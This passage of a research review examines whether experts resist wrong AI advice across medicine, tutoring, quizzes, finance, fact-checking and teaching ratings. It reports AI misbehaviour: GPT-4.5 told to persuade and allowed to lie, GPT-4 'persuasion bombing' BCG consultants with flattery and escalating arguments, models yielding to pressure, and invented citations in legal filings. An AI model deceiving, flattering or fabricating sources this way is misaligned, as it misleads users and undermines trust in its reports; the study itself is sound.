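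A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues think this makes wrong answers falsely appear verifiable. But they didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated them generously because they already found the answer convincing. The gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't show that the citations changed the doctors' minds.

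### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may discover the mistake from what happens to her patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from such evidence. They asked doctors to imagine treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

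The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups. In a second experiment, with different doctors, the drug did not work at all. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
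| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions helped make the labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. To notice that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare recovery rates among just the patients she had treated, which were the same for both labels. The doctors' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for "less sensitive" patients but too high for "highly sensitive" ones.

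In the second experiment, the useful evidence came from untreated patients. On average, each doctor left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. Treated patients did no better, yet doctors rated the drug as moderately effective for the "less sensitive" group and more effective for the other group.

Professional training therefore did not reliably help people correct a false belief, even with the evidence in front of them. But these experiments are a poor test of domain expertise. The disease and the drug were invented, so the doctors could not use their medical knowledge to recognize that the labels were wrong. They needed skill in judging cause and effect from a series of outcomes. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might do better. They also note that the doctors may have assumed somebody had validated the AI system,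 which would make some deference reasonable.

An earlier experiment by the same group found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so doctors evidently make an error that the public also makes. Because the labels in that experiment were not described as coming from AI, the error may have little to do with AI in particular. The 2026 experiments included no members of the public for comparison and no analysis by years of experience, though the doctors had worked for 11 to 13 years on average.

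*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, weakly suggests the same difficulty. Slightly more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 50% of wrong recommendations overall, so frequent errors did not seem to make them more suspicious. The cases differed, though, so later errors may have been harder to spot. Participants also rejected about 16% of the correct recommendations.

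### Whether experience makes a difference

Flawed advice can clearly mislead trained doctors, but showing that experience makes no difference would require a large enough comparison across levels of expertise.

The abstract of the trial by Qazi and colleagues gives one result for all 44 doctors and does not break it down by years of experience. If the researchers had split the doctors into two equal groups by experience, the estimated difference in harm between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 points either way. For example, the difference between a loss of 10 points among senior doctors and 18 among junior ones would not have been statistically significant.

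Chanda and colleagues compared doctors by experience and found that accuracy rose at every level, but that result combines good and bad advice. Only 48 decisions tested whether doctors would keep a right answer when CORA was wrong, which is too few to divide among five or six levels of experience.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven doctors at each of four levels, from those just out of residency to consultant haematologists, who specialise in blood diseases. Each doctor diagnosed five patients from written hospital records, then tried again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and once more after seeing its reasoning. The suggestions helped the two less specialised groups so much that the differences between the four levels were no longer statistically significant. The haematologists,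 who were far more accurate at the start, did not improve significantly.

When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors were much less likely to improve their answers, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. The odds ratio was about 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues grouped doctors whose answers stayed the same with those whose answers got worse, and a list without the right diagnosis could hardly have helped anyone. They don't report whether the effect varied with doctors' experience.

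The best comparison across levels of expertise uses images of skin rather than written cases, but the AI's explanations are written. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a 2026 study led by Orson Xu with nearly 800 participants. Among laypeople, an LLM's explanation raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice.

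Those two results aren't directly comparable. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* explains that laypeople only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases. The comparison between doctors and medical students is more informative because both did the same task. Students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts being able to test the AI's reasoning against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the reasoning as part of the evidence.

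Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more than those who saw it afterward, especially when it came with an LLM's explanation.

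## Experts and novices compared outside medicine

In medicine, job title, skill and confidence usually come together. A senior radiologist would probably outscore a student on a test of reading scans, and would expect to. When such a doctor resists wrong advice, it is hard to tell which of the three is the reason. Studies of tutoring, quizzes and personal finance partly separate them, and the results depend a good deal on which one the researchers used to define expertise.

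### Profession: trained tutors

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 non-tutors recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student well. Under the guidelines, good praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" would fail. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers in advance.

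Everyone studied the guidelines and some examples first. They then judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four kinds of advice from GPT-4: a bare verdict, or a verdict with written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. The researchers arranged for the verdict to be wrong on four of every 20 responses, but never on the first five. Below, the figures for judgments made with AI are averages over the four kinds of advice.

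| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, all responses | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right with AI, all responses | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| AI right: accuracy without its advice | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| AI right: accuracy with its advice | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| AI wrong: accuracy without its advice | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| AI wrong: accuracy with its advice | 30.5% | 20.4% |

When the AI was wrong, non-tutors gave the wrong answer about 80% of the time and tutors about 70%. When it was right, tutors were wrong 18% of the time and non-tutors 11%. Bad advice lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for non-tutors, while good advice raised it by 7 and 11.5 points. Because most of the advice was good, non-tutors were more accurate overall. At these error rates, tutors would do better overall only if the AI were wrong in more than about 42% of cases. GPT-4's verdicts alone were 80% accurate,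 better than either group.

The tutors were no better at the task than the non-tutors, so this is not a clear case of experts losing accuracy because of their scepticism. Without AI, they were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. They were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just studied the same guidelines, so a tutor's training may have added little. Tutors shifted roughly a third less than non-tutors in response to advice, whether it was right or wrong, which is what a general reluctance to take advice would produce. People with better judgement would have resisted only the bad advice more than others did.

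Even the tutors' reluctance to follow advice may not come from being tutors. The non-tutors were 39 years old on average, and people who take paid studies online may be more willing to go along with what a study shows them. AI did not raise one group's accuracy significantly more than the other's (p = 0.34). The evidence is firmer that the two groups treated advice differently. With three of the four kinds of advice, tutors followed wrong verdicts significantly less often and refused right ones significantly more often.

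Written reasoning on its own was the exception. Tutors went wrong on 66% of the responses the AI misjudged when it gave only a verdict, and on 75% when it gave written reasoning, close to the non-tutors' 80%. Across both groups, written reasoning made people follow bad advice more often and reject good advice less often, and their accuracy stayed about the same.

### Tested skill: quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports two tournaments in which 23 quiz players, with from one to more than seven years of competitive experience, played in nine teams. On the questions relevant here, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI.

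The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have resulted in only 77.6%, so the teams achieved the complementarity that the tutors and non-tutors did not.

Teams missed useful advice in about 39 of the 998 cases (3.9%) where their first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in at least one AI's output. In the 666 cases where their first answer was right, they were misled into switching to a wrong one about 11 times (1.7%).

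In 604 of those 666 cases, at least one AI gave the same right answer as the team, so most of the cases were a weak test of whether players could resist bad advice. In the other 62, neither AI gave the team's answer, and players were misled 12.9% of the time, or in about eight cases. The overall figure of 1.7% is low mostly because these players seldom faced bad advice without another AI giving the right answer. A cardiologist working alone with one wrong printout is in a situation closer to those 62 cases.

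The 3.9% is also an average of two very different situations.

| Team's first answer | Missed a right AI answer | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| All | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |

Teams that knew they were guessing accepted almost every correction, while teams that were confident in a wrong answer rejected about one in six, not far below the rate for the professors of ear medicine. Teams did worst when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. This happened only 31 times, but teams missed the right answer in 20 of those cases, about half of all the corrections they missed.

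(The denominators deserve some caution. A first answer is either right or wrong, so the two sets can't overlap, yet together they come to 1,664, and the paper reports only 1,440 decisions.)

The study's best evidence that expertise helps people sort good advice from bad comes from cases where the two AI systems disagreed and one of the available answers was right. Players who relied on their own knowledge picked the right answer about nine times in ten, while those who went by the AI's stated confidence were right little more than half the time.

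The study had no novices, so skill can only be compared across its nine teams. Middling teams struck the best balance between following and refusing AI advice, while a strong team refused too much and a weak one followed too much. According to an appendix, however, high-skill players had better-calibrated trust than low-skill ones, which suggests that skill helped. Nine teams are too few to settle the question, and weaker teams usually had first pick of the AI teammates, so the effect of skill is hard to separate from the effect of advice quality.

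### Self-rating: people who call themselves experts

The easiest way to identify experts is to ask people to rate their own expertise, as Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) did with 240 American investors in *Annie, Are You Okay?* Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. The comparison is between the 88 participants who called themselves advanced or expert and the 152 who called themselves beginner or intermediate.

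| | Higher self-rating | Lower self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Gain in confidence (out of 100) | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Self-rated experts felt less influenced by the conversation and gained less confidence from it, and both differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The differences in behavior, which matter more here, were in the same direction but were not significant after the correction.

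The experiment also gave participants no AI errors to catch, because the researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably put in any order. Moving towards the AI's view was neither a mistake nor an improvement, so the experiment measured only the AI's influence. When the AI tied its arguments to a participant's job, income and values, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable sign that this personalisation worked less well on self-rated experts, though the analysis by expertise was exploratory and could have detected only a large difference.

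The abstention experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues had a much clearer result, which suggests that confident users are not necessarily safe. The 455 participants made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards and retirement savings, answering first alone and then again after advice. Some received AI advice every time, while the others twice saw the message "No advice available". The second group had been told beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest counted as experts. Acceptance on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, was as follows.

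| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts accepted about half as much of it as other people did, although all of it was sound. Some refusals did no harm, because each problem had two good answers and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already chosen the other. Refusing was harmful when the person's first answer was poor. Among self-rated experts in that position, acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later if the AI always gave advice, but did not fall if the AI had declined to answer a couple of times. The decline is not quite statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups at the end (41% with constant advice and 67% without) is.

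Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. Self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes gave no advice, while other participants reported no difference. If this explanation is right, experts may start ignoring an AI that has never given them a bad answer, and making the AI more accurate would not prevent this.

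The researchers also checked whether "perceived expertise" simply reflected skill at the task, and found no sign that it did. People's self-ratings predicted how they responded to an AI that sometimes declined, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. Accuracy was based on only two to six answers per person, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of real skill.

### Why confidence is not competence

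Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show the effect of confidence when the adviser is trying to mislead. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and was allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for four right answers, four wrong ones, or two of each. Students learned the right answer after every conversation.

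In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded over 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong all four times. In a later summary of all four experiments, the researchers reported that people who got feedback sided with the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and with the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback that advantage disappeared, and people sided with the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The doctors with the invented drug had much less clear feedback than this, because nobody told them the right answer, and most professional work provides even less.

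The more confident students were in an answer beforehand, the less often the model persuaded them to change it. But these students had answered only 49% of the original questions correctly, no better than chance. In a pilot with 90 other students, average confidence was 64 out of 100 and average accuracy was 47%. The questions were meant to be difficult, and students were often sure of wrong answers. Confidence therefore makes students resist true corrections as well as false claims.

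Knowledge makes people more likely to start with the right answer, whereas confidence alone only makes them keep their first answer, which raises relative self-reliance (RSR) and lowers relative AI reliance (RAIR). Both effects appeared among the quiz teams, where the confident teams were misled by the AI less often but also missed more of its correct answers. To score high on both measures, people must be able to tell which of their own answers are likely to be wrong.

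Confidence is still somewhat useful as a signal. Jones and colleagues found that assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing for a falsehood, but only among people who had started out very confident. Perhaps those people knew enough about the question to notice a bad argument.

Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 online participants solved two batches of logic problems, and some did a tutorial in between to help them judge their own performance. Those who had misjudged their performance became noticeably better at judging it, but their accuracy under misleading advice barely changed. The estimated effect of the tutorial was a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. This seems at odds with the reanalysis of the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from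 AI. Knowing how accurate one is overall may be less useful than knowing which particular answer to doubt.

### Art and dermatology

Liu also applied the same measures to two earlier studies that seem to offer a comparison of novices and experts. In one, 244 non-experts made 24 judgements about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgements in that field. Both groups answered, saw AI advice that was wrong in five cases, and answered again.

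| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right before advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| AI wrong: right after advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change | −17.2 points | −7.1 points |
| RSR | 0.666 | 0.851 |
| RAIR | 0.306 | 0.100 |

Both groups began at almost the same accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, and the professionals' accuracy fell less than half as much. The ten-point difference may not be due to expertise, because the groups also did different tasks. The wrong advice may have been more plausible about art than about skin, or the AI may have seemed better suited to one subject. People may also be more careful with a diagnosis than with an opinion about a painting, even in an experiment, because a wrong diagnosis can have consequences. The similar baselines do little to rule out these explanations, since 51% accuracy could mean near-guessing on one task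 and partial knowledge on the other. Liu therefore treats the difference as descriptive.

A fair test would give both groups both tasks. If dermatologists resisted wrong advice about skin but followed it about art, their knowledge would be the likely cause. If they resisted both, their resistance would look more like the tutors' reluctance.

The last row of the table gives some reason to suspect that the professionals were reluctant to adopt the AI's answers. When the dermatology professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they changed to its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts judging art. To illustrate, if each group had also been right about half the time on the 19 cases where the AI was right, the non-experts would have gained about 2.9 right answers from the AI and lost 0.9 over the 24 cases. The professionals would have gained about 1.0 and lost 0.4.

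Art participants who did best on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice. This pattern was weaker in dermatology. That could mean the professionals resisted advice a little more selectively, but it could equally be because so few of them changed their minds at all.

### Chess players whose adviser got worse

The advisers' reliability has been roughly constant in the studies so far, except for the assistants that Jones's group deliberately switched. In the chess study that Liu reanalysed, a hundred people chose moves in 30 rounds, first alone and then with AI advice. For one group, the AI's success rate dropped without warning from 80% to 20% after the twentieth round.

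| Rounds | Good final moves |
|---|---|
| 11–20, before the drop | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% |

Liu found no comparable fall in the accuracy of the moves players chose before seeing the advice, so their own ability had not collapsed. Just after the drop, their final accuracy was almost the same as the AI's new success rate, as you would expect if most of them kept following its advice.

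Over the next five rounds they won back 12 of the 49 percentage points they had lost, or about a quarter. Of the 48 players who had done well enough beforehand to give a usable baseline, only about four returned to at least 90% of their earlier level by the end. The players might have recovered further with more than ten rounds. Liu did not separate them by strength, so it is unknown whether stronger players noticed sooner that the advice had gone bad.

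## Experts asked to check AI output

The chess players had to discover that their adviser had become unreliable. Professionals who review AI output as part of their job already know that it may contain mistakes, so a lack of warning doesn't explain the ones they miss.

Checking AI output takes three steps. Suppose a hydrologist reviews an AI-written report that calls a village's well water safe because it contains less than 50 milligrams of nitrogen per litre. She first has to notice that the limit looks odd. Then she has to confirm the error by finding the guideline, which sets the limit at 50 milligrams of nitrate, equivalent to only about 11 milligrams of nitrogen. Finally, she has to change the decision by correcting the report and warning the village. Knowledge of water chemistry helps her notice the odd number, but it doesn't give her the time to look up the guideline or the authority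 to close the well.

### Specialists and AI research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists check "deep research" reports, which AI agents compile by searching the web and combining what they find. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the relevant area. The students wrote research questions about their own specialties, three AI systems produced reports, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test used 15 reports, which implies only about five students.

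The students judged whether the scientific literature supported each of 621 claims, including 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had altered 120 of the test claims to introduce an error and left 23 supported claims unchanged, slightly below the planned ratio of one supported claim to every four unsupported ones. One alteration swapped the names of two studies. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third changed a trait from "among the factors" behind students' listening scores to the "primary factor".

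The students had good reason to be careful, because they knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour. They still judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while reporting high confidence.

That figure is worse than it seems, because anyone who marked every test claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The students' score mostly reflects how many altered claims they caught. They caught about 53% if they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, or about 63% if they were right about only half of the supported ones.

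Lack of knowledge probably explains few of the misses. When the researchers later revealed the test claims and how they had made them, the students agreed with the official answer 99.3% of the time. Confirming an error that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it, but the result suggests that the students usually missed errors they were able to understand.

The test included no novices, so it can't show how much the students' expertise helped. A pilot provides some clues, though Huang and colleagues give no figures. Small mismatches between a checker's specialty and the report's topic made checking slower and less reliable, even when both concerned large language models. Senior researchers, such as faculty members, had broader expertise than PhD students but often paid less attention to fine details. Everyone's attention faded over long sessions, and a single hard claim could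 take hours to settle.

### Why accuracy rose to 90.9%

The students then did three more rounds with help from AI agents, using a stronger agent each time. In each round, the agent checked the same claims and gave a verdict with supporting evidence. When it disagreed with the current label, the student compared the two sets of reasoning and decided which was better. The instructions said that both could be wrong and did not reveal how good the agent was.

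Accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 85%, and finally to 90.9%. The published percentages for the first of these rounds convert to the following counts.

| Student's first judgement | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 stayed right | 19 stayed right, 4 switched to wrong |
| Wrong | 32 switched to right, 8 stayed wrong | 16 stayed wrong |

When the students were right and the agent was wrong, they kept their answer in 19 of 23 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 83%. They accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and it was right, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 80%. The dermatology doctors who used CORA scored about 64% on both measures, and the experts on Barrett's oesophagus accepted only 28% of corrections. The students and the agent also did better together (80%) than either did alone (73% for the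 agent and 61% for the students). With so few students, these rates could be quite different in another group, but they show that specialists who miss many errors on their own can still be good at judging who is right when they and an AI disagree.

It is less clear how much of the rise came from the agents' evidence and how much from seeing the same claims again. In the first of these rounds, the students corrected only claims that the agent had judged correctly, and none of the 16 that both had got wrong. This would suggest that the evidence helped more if the students had rechecked those 16, since a second look should have fixed a few. But the procedure sent back only disagreements, so they may never have rechecked them.

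In a version of the experiment without people, AI agents judged disputes between their own verdicts and another agent's, and were then more accurate than either agent had been alone. There was only one round of judging, so growing familiarity with the reports can't explain the gain. It also made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker one's work or the reverse, which somewhat strengthens the case that the available evidence mattered more than the judge's skill.

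Familiarity may also have helped the students. They spent about two-thirds of their total working time on the initial round, so they knew the reports and the literature better by the time they saw the agents' objections. The agents also got stronger with every round, so the effect of a better agent can't be separated from the effect of another look. Separating them would require a second group of students who re-examined the same disputed claims without the agents' evidence. Even that group would get some help from the agents, because they would know which of hundreds of claims to doubt. The 20-point jump when students first saw an agent's verdicts is probably too large to be due to familiarity alone, but familiarity could account for much of the later gains of about five points each.

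### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

Even someone who notices an error may not act on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing and acting separately. Twelve people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score.

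The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong and told raters to verify its scores rather than copy them. They did not mention that the researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors, all of which a careful viewer could identify from the video alone. An error counts as caught if the rater marked their agreement with the AI score as 1 or 2 out of 5.

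| AI score shown | How often raters rejected it |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10% |
| Planted error of two points | 29% |
| Planted error of three points | 41% |
| Planted error of four points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

Raters failed to reject 45% of four-point errors, even though they had already watched the video and scored it themselves. On a five-point scale, an error of this size replaces the lowest score with the highest, or the highest with the lowest.

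A false-alarm rate of 10% is low, but when errors are rare it still produces more false alarms than correct objections. If 10% of the AI's scores were wrong, 1,000 scores would include 100 errors, and raters would catch 44 of them while also rejecting 90 correct scores. If only 3% were wrong, they would catch about 13 errors and reject about 97 correct scores. Somebody would therefore have to check which objections were justified before changing any scores.

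Raters seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising a rating. But a rater whose own score was already right had no reason to change it after spotting a bad AI score. After seeing a planted error, raters moved towards it and away from the right score in roughly 11 of 312 ratings, only about 17% of their revisions.

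The raters failed to reject more than half of the planted errors, but those errors had little effect on their revised scores because many raters left their own scores unchanged. In a workplace where the AI's score stands unless a person overrules it, the same inaction would let the errors through. When the AI's scores contained no planted errors, AI assistance reduced raters' average error from 0.87 points to 0.73, even though they made few revisions. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because no group rated the videos twice without AI.

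The raters were experts in teaching, but not necessarily in the subject of every video. In a biology video on meiosis, the narration placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

The study's "right" scores are also somewhat uncertain. One researcher set them after reading the raters' discussion and the AI's comments, and the raters agreed only moderately when scoring alone. Some of the false alarms may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion. But such differences could hardly explain why a rater accepted an AI score that was off by four points.

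### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Professionals often check a chatbot's answer by questioning the chatbot itself. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes an analysis of chat logs from 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice on which clothing brand to invest in. The task appears to be the business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong in the 2023 experiment.

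When consultants asked questions or objected, GPT-4 generally produced more statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims to credibility, precise-looking calculations and language that presented the exchange as a partnership. One reply apologized for the confusion, then suggested that the user had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that so much unrequested material could lead users to override their expert judgement.

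Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 validation attempts, including fact-checking, pointing out inconsistencies and disagreeing outright, and says GPT-4 escalated every time. Both this article and Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) give the number of consultants studied as 244, not 72. Both figures could be correct if only 72 of the 244 tried to validate GPT-4's answer in the chat. In that case, about 70% never did, though some of them may have checked the spreadsheet on their own.

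The logs show what GPT-4 wrote, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. To find that out, the researchers would need a comparison group, such as consultants randomly assigned to a version of GPT-4 that answered challenges with a neutral reassessment. Without one, they cannot know how many of the consultants who accepted a wrong answer would have accepted it anyway. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 hardest may also have differed from the rest, for example by having more doubts to begin with. Whatever effect GPT-4's arguments had, most consultants who used it in the 2023 experiment still chose the right brand.

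Some of the escalation may also have happened because the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its answers, and asking three times will probably produce more reasons than asking once. It would be more worrying if GPT-4 had defended wrong conclusions as strongly as right ones, but testing that requires cases where its first answer was right.

Downes (2026) doubts that the case has a correct answer, but most of the consultants who worked without AI chose the brand that graders counted as right. Downes's other objection, that the model dates from 2023, is more serious, because later tests of language models have often found nearly the opposite problem.

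### Models that give way too easily

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o ended up with the right answer in only about 27% of cases after sustained misleading arguments. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that seven generative AI models also gave way to misinformed pressure and argument.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave way less often when their original answer was right than when it was wrong, so a concession is some evidence of an error. But a casual, confident assertion that the model was wrong persuaded models more than other kinds of challenge did, so the response could depend on an expert's tone as well as the merits of her objection. An expert who doubts a correct answer may get an apology and a wrong answer that matches her own.

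Arguing with a chatbot is an unreliable way to check its answers, because chatbots sometimes defend their errors and sometimes abandon correct answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* suggests opening a new session and asking the chatbot to evaluate the disagreement, which is similar to how the PhD students compared two sets of reasoning. Walsh relays the BCG researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat, ask for neutral answers and use separate AI systems as critics. These ideas are sensible, but the chat logs can't show whether they work.

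Newer models can also be very persuasive when persuasion is the task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, largely because they could supply more information more quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system only when it had to write at human speed and length. The experts were doing the persuading, so the result does not show how well specialists would resist wrong answers in their own fields. It does suggest that how much GPT-4 wrote to the consultants may have mattered more than its apologies and flattery.

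### Mistakes that need a specialist and mistakes that need patience

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each participant chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system 12 questions about them. They first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

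The examples below come from this study and from earlier work by the same researchers, who used it to develop the list.

| Mistake | What a checker needs to catch it |
|---|---|
| Expanding "BVI noise" as "boundary value problem" when it means "blade vortex interaction" | Knowledge of aircraft noise |
| Explaining a diffractive optic by processes such as reflection, refraction and absorption, which are not the principle it works on | Knowledge of optics |
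| Treating a crash as part of a safety system's "nominal operation" | Knowledge of how engineers use the term |
| Leaving out the main test of a microphone array | Knowledge of the project's history |
| Citing page 13 of a ten-page article, or table 19 of a paper with four tables | The paper |
| Using a different symbol from the one in the paper's equation | The paper |
| Giving the wrong co-authors or journal for a reference | A library catalogue |

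Without prompting, all ten scientists noticed places where the system had misinterpreted their work. Only one deliberately checked its citations, and another happened to notice a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight found invented citation details, but none reported a new kind of misinterpretation. They had already found the conceptual mistakes through their own knowledge, but mainly needed a reminder to look for the false references.

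The list always came second, so rereading may explain some of these discoveries, as it may have for the PhD students. But if rereading were the main reason, the scientists would probably have found more misinterpretations too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists had skipped the references because they did not know that AI systems often invent them, and because checking each one takes time.

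Earlier, two of the researchers' own domain experts and a specialist in language technology had separately described the errors in 68 answers. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the domain experts and 14 only by the language specialist. In the microphone example, the language specialist saw that the answer lacked important information, but only the domain expert recognised that it had left out the main round of tests. The partial overlap suggests that knowledge of the subject and knowledge of AI lead people to notice partly different things, although the number of labels doesn't show how many errors each side caught.

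The AI system was built on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes. The share of errors the scientists caught is unknown, because nobody had a complete list of the errors. The scientists had also written the papers themselves, so they could recognise a missing result from memory. Most people who ask an AI system about a paper didn't write it and would have to find the result in the text.

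The low catch rates in the other two checking studies are better evidence that knowledgeable people skip checks they could do than that they fail to recognise conceptual mistakes in their own field. In the study of research reports, the published examples of altered claims are mostly errors that a careful reader could find by opening the cited source. In the video study, the researchers excluded planted errors that took outside knowledge of the subject to catch.

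Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that software should check references, page numbers and notation so that experts can look for missing arguments and misunderstood concepts. Asking experts to do all of these checks by hand may not be practical. Working through the 34 questions tired the scientists, even though each had only 12 answers to check.

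## AI errors that professionals let through in practice

The scientists and PhD students in those checking experiments knew their answers were being studied. A lawyer or researcher at work usually learns of a missed AI error only when a judge, an opponent or a stranger finds it. Courts, conference organisers and independent analysts now keep records of such errors, most of them citations of cases or papers that don't exist.

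### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* because their brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

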